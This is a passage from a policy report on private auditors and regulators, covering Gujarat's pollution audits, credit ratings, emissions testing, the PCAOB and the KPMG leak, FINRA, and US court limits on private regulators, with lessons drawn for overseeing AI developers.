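Gujarat adopted part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), in 2012 the board's leaders approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic experts. A court had created the scheme, so they needed a court's permission to change it, which took until 2015. Since March of that year, software has assigned auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulators can influence the match. An April 2020 notice, which Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reproduces, delayed that year's audits because of the pandemic but kept the random allotment.

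The board did not keep the backchecks. 3ie, which had funded the study, wrote in its summary that the new guidelines would have auditors' work "double-checked for accuracy", but in 2019 board officials were still reviewing the reports themselves, and nobody was returning to the factories to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. No official explained why, but 3ie suggested that the board might have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors might have resisted.

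The board removed the plant's power to dismiss its auditor but left the chance of detection largely as it was, so J-PAL is too generous in saying that the board expanded "the tested reforms" across the state. Since the experiment never tried assignment without backchecks, its 80% figure doesn't apply to the system Gujarat has actually run.

Factories in Gujarat still pay for their audits, but they pay a fixed amount and cannot choose who receives it. In the experiment, the researchers raised the money. This difference may not matter much, because a fee distorts an audit mainly when the firm paying it can withhold it, raise it or give it to another auditor.

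Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, two other Indian states, studied the reform but made no changes. As of 2019, they required factories only to file a yearly statement certifying their own compliance. The national government moved closer to Gujarat's approach in August 2025, when it issued the Environment Audit Rules. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules assign registered auditors to projects at random and bar them from auditing projects they previously consulted on. However, Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that payment can create.

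Under India's national rules, the government officer's view prevails when an officer and an auditor disagree. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises this for reducing private audits to advice. The rule offers some protection against a dishonest auditor, but less against a dishonest or frightened official. Such an official could overrule an honest auditor, although a senior civil servant must approve the decision and the reasons must be in writing. Publishing the reports would let outsiders judge these disputes, but the rules require only a public register of auditors. When the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, promoted the audits in June 2026 as a way to curb illegal mining (*Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining*, 2026), the national system assigned auditors at random but imposed no general duty to publish their findings.

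### When the borrower pays for its credit rating

Researchers who study other markets have mostly had to rely on changes that somebody else made. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, are a good case because they changed who pays them. Investors used to buy the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

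Moody's switched from charging investors to charging issuers for corporate bond ratings in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings both agencies gave the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched, which removes most differences between borrowers. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. Once it charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

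Ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, because the issuer would pay higher fees or had weaker credit. Other things may have changed at Standard & Poor's around 1974, and the evidence comes from one agency's single switch to charging issuers. But it is hard to think of another change that would have favoured mainly the clients who would pay the most or gain the most from a higher rating.

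Duflo and colleagues cite two more recent studies that found similar patterns. Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency that charges issuers with one that charges investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings of the same companies was wider where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The agency's surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings, was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, so the agency evidently had the knowledge to do better. The size of the disagreement between the teams predicted later downgrades.

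### When the client can go next door

Competition usually improves a service for the person who pays for it. But a client paying for an audit may want a lenient one, and the people the audit protects have no say in who performs it.

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines the rise of Fitch as a third large rating agency. As Fitch gained market share, the ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's went up. They also became less informative, matching the interest rates that investors demanded less closely and predicting defaults less well. The weaker prediction of defaults matters because higher ratings alone could have meant that borrowers had become safer. If so, the ratings should have predicted defaults as well as before.

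The largest study of this kind, *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), analysed about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 testing stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state licenses private garages to run the tests and fixes the price, so garages cannot compete by charging less, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

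Each additional competing station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after accounting for its make, model, age, mileage and area. The increase is small partly because 93% of cars passed anyway. Bennett and colleagues estimate that each extra competitor led a station to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until there were about six competitors.

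Several comparisons help to rule out other possible differences between garages in crowded and isolated areas as the cause of the higher pass rates. Stations that tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars or utility vans, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise where more garages were nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

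A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored warnings, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which take time to run again. The test allowed two incomplete self-checks for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one for newer cars, which made this trick harder to use on newer cars. Competition raised pass rates among the older cars but made little difference among the newer ones. This suggests that a test with less room for discretion can protect an auditor from pressure even when clients are free to leave.

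Competition increased leniency several times as much at new garages as at established ones. New garages had few regular customers, and 40% closed within a year. When they had no rivals nearby, though, they were slightly stricter than established garages.

All this happened under state supervision. In 2010 New York's Department of Motor Vehicles carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of testing stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. These checks may well have prevented worse behaviour, but they did not remove the effect of competition.

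Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, uses a mathematical model to show that a competitive market of many small firms can still resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the wrongdoing provokes an emotional reaction in the people who would have to commit it. An auditor might specialise in demanding clients who need a credible certificate, for example. However, clearing the warning light on a stranger's car or rounding a borrower's rating up by one grade probably provokes little emotion.

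These findings are a problem for proposals that would let AI companies choose among competing licensed verifiers. Supporters expect competition to produce better methods and lower prices, and it may. But it would also give each verifier a reason to fear losing clients to a more lenient competitor, and a government would have to detect leniency often enough that the risk of being caught outweighs that fear.

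### Capture without a bribe

Little of this behaviour requires a bribe. Bennett and colleagues note that undercover operations had found few bribes to individual inspectors, who mostly earned hourly wages. Pierce and Snyder had earlier found that inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new garage. An inspector could be strict at one garage and lenient at another without any personal payment, because leniency was part of how the second garage did business.

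Some auditors may favour the client without knowing it. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that when the evidence is ambiguous, people tend to reach the conclusion that suits them and sincerely believe that they have been objective. In one of their experiments, professional auditors judged the same doubtful accounts after imagining that they had been hired either by the company or by an outsider dealing with it. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, although nobody had paid them to do so and they had no real client to lose.

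If this is right, punishment has a limited effect on such errors, because an auditor cannot weigh p × L against a bias it doesn't notice. The evidence from Gujarat tests this only partially. Auditors there changed their reports when their incentives changed, which suggests that many had knowingly misreported, and figures clustered just below a legal limit don't look like honest mistakes. But the new system also gave auditors clients they owed nothing, so it would have weakened any unconscious loyalty too. Such bias probably matters more when an auditor exercises judgement than when it reads an instrument.

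Familiarity can have a similar effect. Companies that buy goods from overseas factories often require audits of working conditions, and *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, and fewer when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. The first result may arise because factories fix their problems after the first visit. Both results are correlations, but the second is consistent with what happened in Gujarat and in the bond market.

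The prospect of a job with the client can also influence an auditor. Credit rating analysts sometimes leave to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before they moved, the analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not of the other companies they covered, so general leniency is an unlikely explanation. A firm-wide rule about fees would not have caught this, because the reward went to the analyst and not to the agency.

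### Rotation and consulting bans

Rotation limits how long an auditor can keep a client. It reduces V, since a client that must leave next year can offer little future business, and it may raise p, because the next auditor could discover what the last one overlooked. Three former SEC chairmen argued for mandatory rotation when Congress was rewriting American audit law in 2002, but the final law did not require companies to change audit firms.

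Gujarat's old scheme already required rotation after three years, and auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as within the pollution limit. Rotation could not remove the incentive to be lenient, because an auditor known for leniency could replace a departing client with another plant that wanted the same service. Rotation leaves the client in control if the client picks the next auditor. A successor that wants work from similar companies also has little reason to expose its predecessor.

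Better evidence supports a milder form of rotation, which replaces the partner in charge but keeps the audit firm. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied this in China, using data on how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts, which outsiders normally can't observe. Corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner may have been more careful because a colleague was about to see the work. The improvement was in the years around the change, so it doesn't show that rotation keeps partners honest throughout their tenure.

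Frequent changes of auditor also make it harder to audit a complicated company, which takes time to understand. Duflo and colleagues suggest that regulators in complicated industries could assign auditors for longer than a year. The client still wouldn't choose its auditor, and the auditor would have time to learn the business, but the two might become friendlier.

A ban on consulting reduces V in a different way, by preventing an auditor from earning more from advising a client than from auditing it. It also stops auditors from judging their own advice. Since 2002, American law has restricted the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit, in response to scandals such as Enron's collapse.

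The evidence from that period was mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found in 2002 that companies paying their auditors more for other services showed more signs of adjusting their reported earnings. In the same year, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no link between consulting fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a struggling company might not survive. These results are compatible, since an auditor might indulge a good client over a debatable accounting choice but still warn of a likely bankruptcy, because a bankruptcy would bring lawsuits and publicity. Neither study assigned consulting contracts at random, and companies that buy a lot of advice may differ from others in ways that affect their accounts.

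The effect of a consulting ban depends on where the auditor's income comes from. A New York garage earned $11 or $27 for an emissions test but could earn more than $2,000 a year from servicing and repairing a single car. Separating testing from repairs would have removed most of what the garage stood to lose by failing a customer. Bond-rating agencies, however, became more generous when the issuer paid for the rating itself, and a consulting ban would leave that fee in place.

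Paying auditors more, another common suggestion, has little effect on its own, because an auditor that nobody checks can keep the extra money and write the same report. Higher pay helps when it gives an auditor more to lose. Duflo and colleagues cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

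### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Defenders of private auditing reply that auditors already have a strong reason to tell the truth. A certificate is worth buying only if people believe it, so an auditor that lies for one client endangers its business with all the others. L therefore includes the whole value of the auditor's reputation. Suppose, again for illustration, that every client is worth 100 and all would leave after a scandal. With q at 0.5 and p at 0.02, shading one report no longer pays once the auditor has more than 25 other clients. By this argument, large auditors should be more reliable than small ones, and a market with a few large firms should be safer than one with many.

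Some evidence supports the idea that an established business has more to protect. *What Does Reputation Buy?*, a companion study by the same four economists, found signs that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. New York's new garages were eager to please customers in crowded areas, which also fits the idea.

But the calculation assumes that the auditor slants only one report in a client's favor. An auditor that is routinely lenient gains from many clients, and a scandal can ruin it only once. Rating agencies were well known and had few competitors, yet their ratings rose when issuers began paying for them. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that even very concentrated markets need regulatory oversight to keep reports reliable.

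The kind of reputation that wins an auditor business also depends on what its clients want. A company that needs to convince sceptical investors may pay extra for a strict auditor. A factory that needs a report only to meet a legal requirement would rather have an auditor known for giving no trouble, and in Gujarat that reputation could also win business. Which reputation wins more business depends on whether the people who rely on the reports can choose the auditor, and on how often someone checks the reports' accuracy.

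## What has public supervision of private regulators achieved in finance?

Auditors in Gujarat became more honest when someone repeated their measurements. The United States has supervised private overseers in finance for much longer and on a far larger scale. Since 2003 the PCAOB has inspected the accounting firms that audit listed companies, though the companies still pay the firms that audit them. Stockbrokers answer to FINRA, which they fund and the SEC supervises.

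### After Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in off-the-books partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. Andersen employees destroyed Enron documents as the scandal broke. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm gave up auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had almost no business left.

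The case counts against the idea that reputation keeps auditors honest. Andersen indulged this client despite having more than 2,000 other listed clients to lose.

Until 2002 the accounting profession policed itself through peer review, in which large firms examined one another's work every three years. Andersen published Deloitte's favourable review of its work about a month after Enron, an Andersen client, went bankrupt. Another client, the telephone company WorldCom, then admitted that it had misreported billions of dollars of expenses. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

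### How the PCAOB supervises auditors

A listed company still hires and pays its own auditor, although the Act moved the choice from the company's managers to a committee of independent directors. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five board members and approves its standards and budget. Exactly two of the members must be or have been certified accountants. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies, in proportion to their market value. Audit firms also pay some fees, but they cannot cut off funding for the PCAOB, which inspects them, by refusing to pay.

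PCAOB inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least every three years. They choose audits, mostly those they consider risky, and review the auditor's working papers to see whether the evidence supported the conclusion. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the client. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's general quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. It can also fine auditors or cancel their registration, subject to appeal to the SEC.

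In the auditor's calculation, inspections raise p, the chance that someone detects a bad audit, and penalties raise L, the auditor's loss if caught. Neither changes the client's power to hire a different auditor.

### Did investors believe the accounts more?

The broadest test of the new system is by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*. They reasoned that investors react more strongly to news they believe. When a company announces profits above or below what analysts forecast, its share price moves, and the size of that movement for a given surprise is a rough measure of how credible the accounts are:

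three-day share return = a + b × earnings surprise

Here the return is the part of the stock's return that general market movements do not explain, and b is the earnings response coefficient. The larger b is, the further the same earnings surprise moves the price, up or down.

The PCAOB began with limited inspections of the four largest firms in 2003 and full inspections in 2004. Gipper and colleagues compared the American clients of large auditors with foreign companies that also traded on American exchanges but whose foreign auditors the PCAOB did not at first inspect. Both groups went through the same market upheavals. The share-price response to a given earnings surprise rose by almost 20% for the American companies relative to the foreign ones, so a surprise that had moved a share price by 1% before would now move it by nearly 1.2%.

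The timing fits the inspections fairly well. The difference became statistically significant after the PCAOB published its 2003 reports and grew after the full inspections. But Sarbanes-Oxley changed much else in those years, including the rules on companies' internal controls, and investors had just watched Enron and WorldCom collapse. Gipper and colleagues therefore looked at companies that were exempt from the main internal-control requirement, and found an even stronger effect. The result also did not depend on former Andersen clients, which had the most reason to reassure investors themselves.

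Inspections of small auditors were rolled out over three years, so the paper could also compare clients of auditors inspected early with clients of those inspected later, without using any foreign companies. The coefficient rose in this comparison too. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because most of the Act's other provisions took effect at different times from these inspections.

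The paper acknowledges most of its limits. It measures only what investors believed, and analysts' forecasts are an imperfect guide to what investors had expected. It cannot separate the effect of inspections from that of the new standards and penalties, and it does not compare benefits with costs. Leuz had been an economic adviser to the PCAOB and Gipper a research fellow there, but the PCAOB did not fund the work.

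### Did audits improve?

An inspectorate that did little could in principle still reassure investors. Some evidence about the audits themselves comes from outside the United States, because the PCAOB also inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in America. Some governments, including China's until 2022, kept its inspectors out. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux, cited by Gipper and colleagues, compared foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and had clients that manipulated their earnings less. The two groups had shown no visible difference before inspections began. The pattern also held in countries with their own audit regulator, so the PCAOB seems to have added something to local supervision.

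Governments that refuse inspections may differ from others in ways that matter for audits, though the similarity beforehand makes this less of a worry.

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied how American auditors responded to bad inspection results. Auditors of larger listed companies must assess the controls that each company uses to prevent errors in its accounts. Where inspectors had found more faults in these assessments, auditors later failed more clients' controls. The extra failures included clients whose accounts were wrong at the time, so at least some were deserved and not just a way for auditors to protect themselves. Audit fees also rose, which is consistent with auditors doing more work and passing on the cost.

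Inspection may also drive out the worst auditors. In a 2011 study, DeFond and Lennox found that more than 600 small auditors left the market for listed companies after the Act. Those that left tended to be worse than those that stayed, and the auditors that replaced them were more likely to warn that a client might not survive. Some of the improvement came from a change in who did the auditing, unlike in Gujarat, where existing auditors changed their behaviour.

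PCAOB inspections can affect companies that the PCAOB has no power over. In *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, Shroff studied foreign companies outside American regulation that shared an auditor with companies subject to it. The foreign companies' reporting improved after the PCAOB inspected their auditor, evidently because auditors that fix their methods for one client use some of the same methods for others.

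Inspections seem to partly substitute for lawsuits. *Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?* used 34,559 yearly observations of client companies from 2005 to 2019. Inspection findings and litigation risk were each associated with better audits, but the association with litigation risk was weaker where inspectors had found more faults. These are correlations, and auditors with many faults differ from others, but the result suggests that an overseer matters most where injured investors cannot easily sue.

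Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman, however, found in 2010 that companies did not seem to use inspection reports when choosing auditors. They argued that outsiders in some respects knew less about an audit firm than they had under peer review, because the PCAOB withheld its overall criticisms. The reports may therefore have worked more by frightening auditors than by informing their customers.

Auditors also still make many mistakes. PCAOB staff reported that in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the share fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors pick risky audits, so these rates don't represent audits in general. Aobdia, who has studied the findings as a measure of audit quality, notes that inspectors can fault an auditor's work even when the company's accounts are accurate.

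The PCAOB has penalized the largest audit firms far less often than it has found faults in their work. By 2019, according to the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, its inspectors had found 808 seriously defective audits by the American arms of the four largest firms. It had brought 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their staff, with fines totaling $6.5 million. Most bad audits do not involve misconduct, so far fewer cases than defective audits should be expected, but $6.5 million over some 16 years is trivial for firms of that size. If inspections did improve audits, it was probably more because of repeated visits, embarrassment and the fear of lawsuits than because of fines.

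On balance, the PCAOB has moderately improved auditing. Several studies using different comparison groups found improvements, and hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to explain all of these results. Nobody has established whether the gain was worth its cost, or how much of it a cheaper system could have achieved.

### The stolen inspection lists

KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, did badly in the PCAOB's inspections in the mid-2010s and wanted better results. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB inspector, who brought confidential documents with him, including a list of the KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Another inspector, Cynthia Holder, passed him information and then joined KPMG too. Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG, gave Holder the inspection plans for the next two years.

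KPMG staff used the lists to review the audits that inspectors would open, and improved the files after the audits were finished. The scheme ended in February 2017, when a KPMG partner reported it inside the firm and KPMG told the regulators. The firm dismissed five partners, including the head of its American audit practice, and one other employee. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts in an SEC order and paid $50 million in a settlement that also covered its auditors' cheating on training exams.

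The inspectors in effect sold knowledge of where the PCAOB would look. This differs from the usual capture through jobs, in which an official goes easy on a future employer, because there is little sign that the inspectors wrote kinder reports. An auditor that knows which files will be opened can prepare those and neglect the rest, so p falls to almost nothing for every audit off the list. The inspection results also stop measuring quality, so KPMG's scores might have risen without any investor getting a better audit.

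The PCAOB can hardly avoid hiring from the big firms, or losing people to them, because few others know how to audit a multinational bank. Waiting periods between jobs would help, but Wada was still at the PCAOB when he leaked its inspection list. An overseer can do more by choosing its targets at the last moment and letting very few people see the list. Someone at KPMG reported the leak, but that was lucky, and an oversight system should not depend on it.

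### A regulator paid for by brokers

FINRA, a private Delaware corporation, took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. According to Carlton Fields' *FINRA's Sky Isn't Falling Just Yet*, it makes and enforces rules, runs the exams that brokers must pass, and refers suspected fraud and insider trading to the SEC. It can also suspend brokers or expel them from the industry. Member firms pay most of its costs through fees.

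Brokers pay FINRA, the body that punishes them, which is a clear conflict of interest. It is weaker than the auditor's conflict, because a broker cannot take its fees to a more lenient rival. The industry could still influence FINRA through its board. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, but FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors. Medical associations dominated the Joint Commission's board in the mid-2000s, which made it much closer than FINRA to being its industry's own body.

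FINRA does make large and unpopular decisions. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and restitution, then its largest penalty. The evidence about ordinary brokers is more mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public register to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were around five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Employers chose to hire them, but FINRA sets the rules for when offenders can stay in the industry.

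The register had gaps because FINRA's arbitration system allowed brokers to have complaints deleted. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found that brokers who had obtained a deletion were more than three times as likely as the average broker to face new misconduct findings. FINRA made deletions harder to get in 2023, which counts in its favour, although outsiders had complained about the practice for years.

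No study compares FINRA with a similar market that lacks it, so there is no evidence on FINRA comparable to that on PCAOB inspections. We can describe what FINRA did in particular cases, but it is much harder to say how brokers would have behaved under the SEC alone.

### Madoff and Stanford

Bernard Madoff's firm belonged to FINRA and to its predecessor, and Madoff had sat on the predecessor's board. His investment business was a fraud that paid old clients with new clients' money. When it collapsed in December 2008, its statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist, and clients had lost more than $17 billion that they had deposited. Two months later, the SEC accused Allen Stanford, whose brokerage was also a FINRA member, of selling about $7 billion in fraudulent certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua.

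FINRA replied that both frauds were largely outside its authority. Madoff ran his through an advisory business, and the SEC, not FINRA, supervises investment advisers. In the other case, examiners had doubted whether a foreign bank's certificates were securities.

A special committee of FINRA's board accepted part of this defence in 2009. It also found that the organisation had received warnings about Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, and that examiners of Madoff's firm had come across facts they should have pursued. FINRA then set up a fraud-detection office and a whistleblower unit, and it asked for authority over advisers, which Congress has not given it.

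The SEC had full authority and did no better. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and carried out three examinations and two investigations without properly checking whether the trades were real. SEC examiners in Texas had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a similar scheme. The private regulator and its public supervisor missed the same frauds, so having both gave little extra protection.

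Madoff's auditor was a firm with one active accountant. The PCAOB could not inspect it because the SEC had repeatedly excused the auditors of privately owned brokers from registering. Congress closed this gap in 2010. An inspection might have exposed the fraud quickly, since a competent auditor would have asked an outside custodian to confirm that the shares existed. A checker with limited powers needs a clear duty to report suspicions, and someone else must be required to act on them.

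### When may a private body use public power?

American courts limit how much government power Congress can give to private regulators. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes the challengers' argument as a dilemma. If the regulator is private, Congress may have given it too much power with too little supervision. If it is part of the government, the Constitution controls how its officers are appointed.

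A body's legal label does not settle whether it is public or private. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), courts ask whether the government created the body for public purposes and permanently keeps the power to appoint most of its directors. Some courts also consider who controls its budget and daily work.

A small Nevada accounting firm that the PCAOB had criticised challenged the board in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, and both sides accepted that the board was part of the government. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld the way its members are appointed but objected to their job security. The SEC could remove them only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. It held that these two layers of protection gave the president too little control over the board. By five votes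 to four, the Court struck down the board members' protection but allowed the PCAOB to continue operating.

The 2010 decision left the board in place but made it less independent of whoever runs the SEC. In 2026 the SEC removed four of the board's five members, as Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports.

The basic rule for private bodies comes from two coal cases. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers set wages and hours for everyone else in the district. Four years later it upheld a system in which boards of producers only proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court held that a private body may help regulate if it works under an agency with authority over it.

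The Court applied this generously in 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private nonprofit calculates figures that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses to set what telephone companies pay towards universal service. Challengers complained that the agency rubber-stamped the figures. The Court found it sufficient that the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

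### FINRA in court

Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, has taken the case against FINRA furthest. In 2022, a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices. It ordered Alpine to stop and to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that in April 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of breaking the order more than 35,000 times and began fast-track proceedings to expel it.

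In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An expelled broker must stop trading at once, so a later victory at the SEC might come too late to save the business. All three judges agreed on the need for prior review but split two to one on FINRA's wider powers, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) reports, and the majority did not decide whether the government must appoint FINRA's officers. FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews a fast-track expulsion before it takes effect. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025).

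In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell ruled mostly for FINRA. She held that it is a private body, that the SEC supervises it closely enough, and that Alpine's case should be dismissed. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) explains that one claim, that brokers facing penalties are entitled to a jury, has to go straight to an appeals court. Alpine plans another appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

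A federal court in North Carolina was more critical of FINRA in March 2026, although it dismissed the case. The broker Frank Black had sued while the SEC was still reviewing his penalties, and he lost the right to challenge FINRA in a district court when the SEC finished before a judge was assigned. The court nevertheless wrote that FINRA "subverts the constitutional design", as quoted by Black's lawyers at Pacific Legal Foundation in *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* (2026), a title that overstates what the dismissal decided. They report that the SEC took 11 years to lift Black's lifetime ban and cut his fine from nearly $250,000 to $73,500. Such a slow review gives brokers formal protection but little practical help while they wait. Black is appealing, and brokers now raise similar objections in FINRA's hearings, as in FINRA's *OHO Order 26-13* (2026).

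### The horseracing cases

The dispute most likely to reach the Supreme Court is about the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit. In 2020 Congress gave it the job of fighting doping and making racetracks safer, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Five of the Authority's nine governors come from outside the industry. Congress copied the system from the regulation of stockbrokers.

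The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules, but the law modeled on that arrangement at first let the FTC only approve or reject the Authority's rules. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in 2022 for that reason. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC power to rewrite the rules, and the courts have since accepted that part of the law.

The courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority can open an investigation, demand records, search stables and impose a fine, and an FTC judge and then the FTC itself can reconsider the penalty from scratch. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled in June that this review comes too late, because the FTC has no say over whom the Authority investigates, searches or charges. It described a woman who received a $55,000 fine and a 48-month ban, appealed to the FTC and then settled, so the agency never ruled on her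 penalty. By the time of the ruling, the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, had upheld the same powers in December 2025. It stressed that the FTC can review any penalty and write rules that restrict how the Authority investigates, even requiring permission before each case. The Sixth Circuit was satisfied with control the FTC could choose to use, while the Fifth Circuit looked at the control the law required.

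The federal government sides with the Sixth Circuit. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a jockey accused of whipping a horse too often. The Authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty, but the FTC can watch the same video and decide afresh, so the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation. Such review works well for a video but less well for a search, which nobody can undo afterwards. In August 2026 the government asked the Supreme Court to take up the Fifth Circuit's ruling. The Congressional Research Service listed the requests as pending on September 8.

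If the Court adopts the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, FINRA could lose a similar challenge, because it also investigates and punishes before most government review takes place. But courts could still treat FINRA differently, because the SEC has stronger powers than the FTC, including the power to suspend FINRA's registration.

### What this allows for AI

These rulings do not concern AI, but they indicate which jobs Congress could safely give to a private AI regulator.

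| Job given to the private body | Nearest precedent | Legal position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report findings to an agency that decides | FCC's nonprofit | Upheld in 2025 |
| Draft rules that an agency can rewrite | Horseracing rules after the 2022 change | Upheld by the appeals courts that ruled |
| Investigate and fine, with agency review later | Horseracing enforcement; FINRA | Appeals courts disagree |
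| Shut out a firm before any agency review | Alpine's expulsion | Blocked in 2024 by a preliminary ruling |
| Let some companies bind their competitors | Coal wages and hours | Struck down in 1936 |

An auditor that examines a frontier developer and gives the government its opinion is legally secure. The nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose probably is too, at least in setting standards, because the government would have the final say over them. The private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets are more open to legal challenge because they would write requirements and penalise violations themselves. If a federal law created them, the Fifth Circuit would very likely object unless an agency controlled the penalties. Letting companies choose their regulator would not obviously solve this problem, since they would still have to choose one.

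The problem is worse when a decision is urgent. A private body that discovered a dangerous model might want to stop its release that day, which could damage a small developer as much as expulsion damaged Alpine. FINRA's solution in its own case, having the private body prepare the order and an official sign it, would also work here. The agency would need someone available at any hour who is competent to judge the evidence.

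These limits apply to federal power. A state that licenses AI auditors would have to follow its own constitution, and some states have rules against giving public power to private bodies. The federal guarantee of due process would still protect companies from an oversight body that their competitors controlled.

Meeting the legal standard is also weak evidence that a body deserves trust. An agency can satisfy the Constitution under the 2025 decision even if it approves everything without reading it, at least where the private body's role is advisory. The PCAOB got its results by examining the auditors' files, which no court had required it to do.

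## Do private certifiers keep unsafe products off the market?

A product certifier has to find a fault before anyone gets hurt, whereas an accounting auditor examines a company's books after the year has ended. Private laboratories approve most of the electrical equipment in American workplaces. Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, and a British certificate helped sell the cladding that burned on Grenfell Tower. In Bangladesh, unions and clothing brands jointly ran factory inspections after a building collapse killed more than 1,100 workers.

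### Underwriters Laboratories

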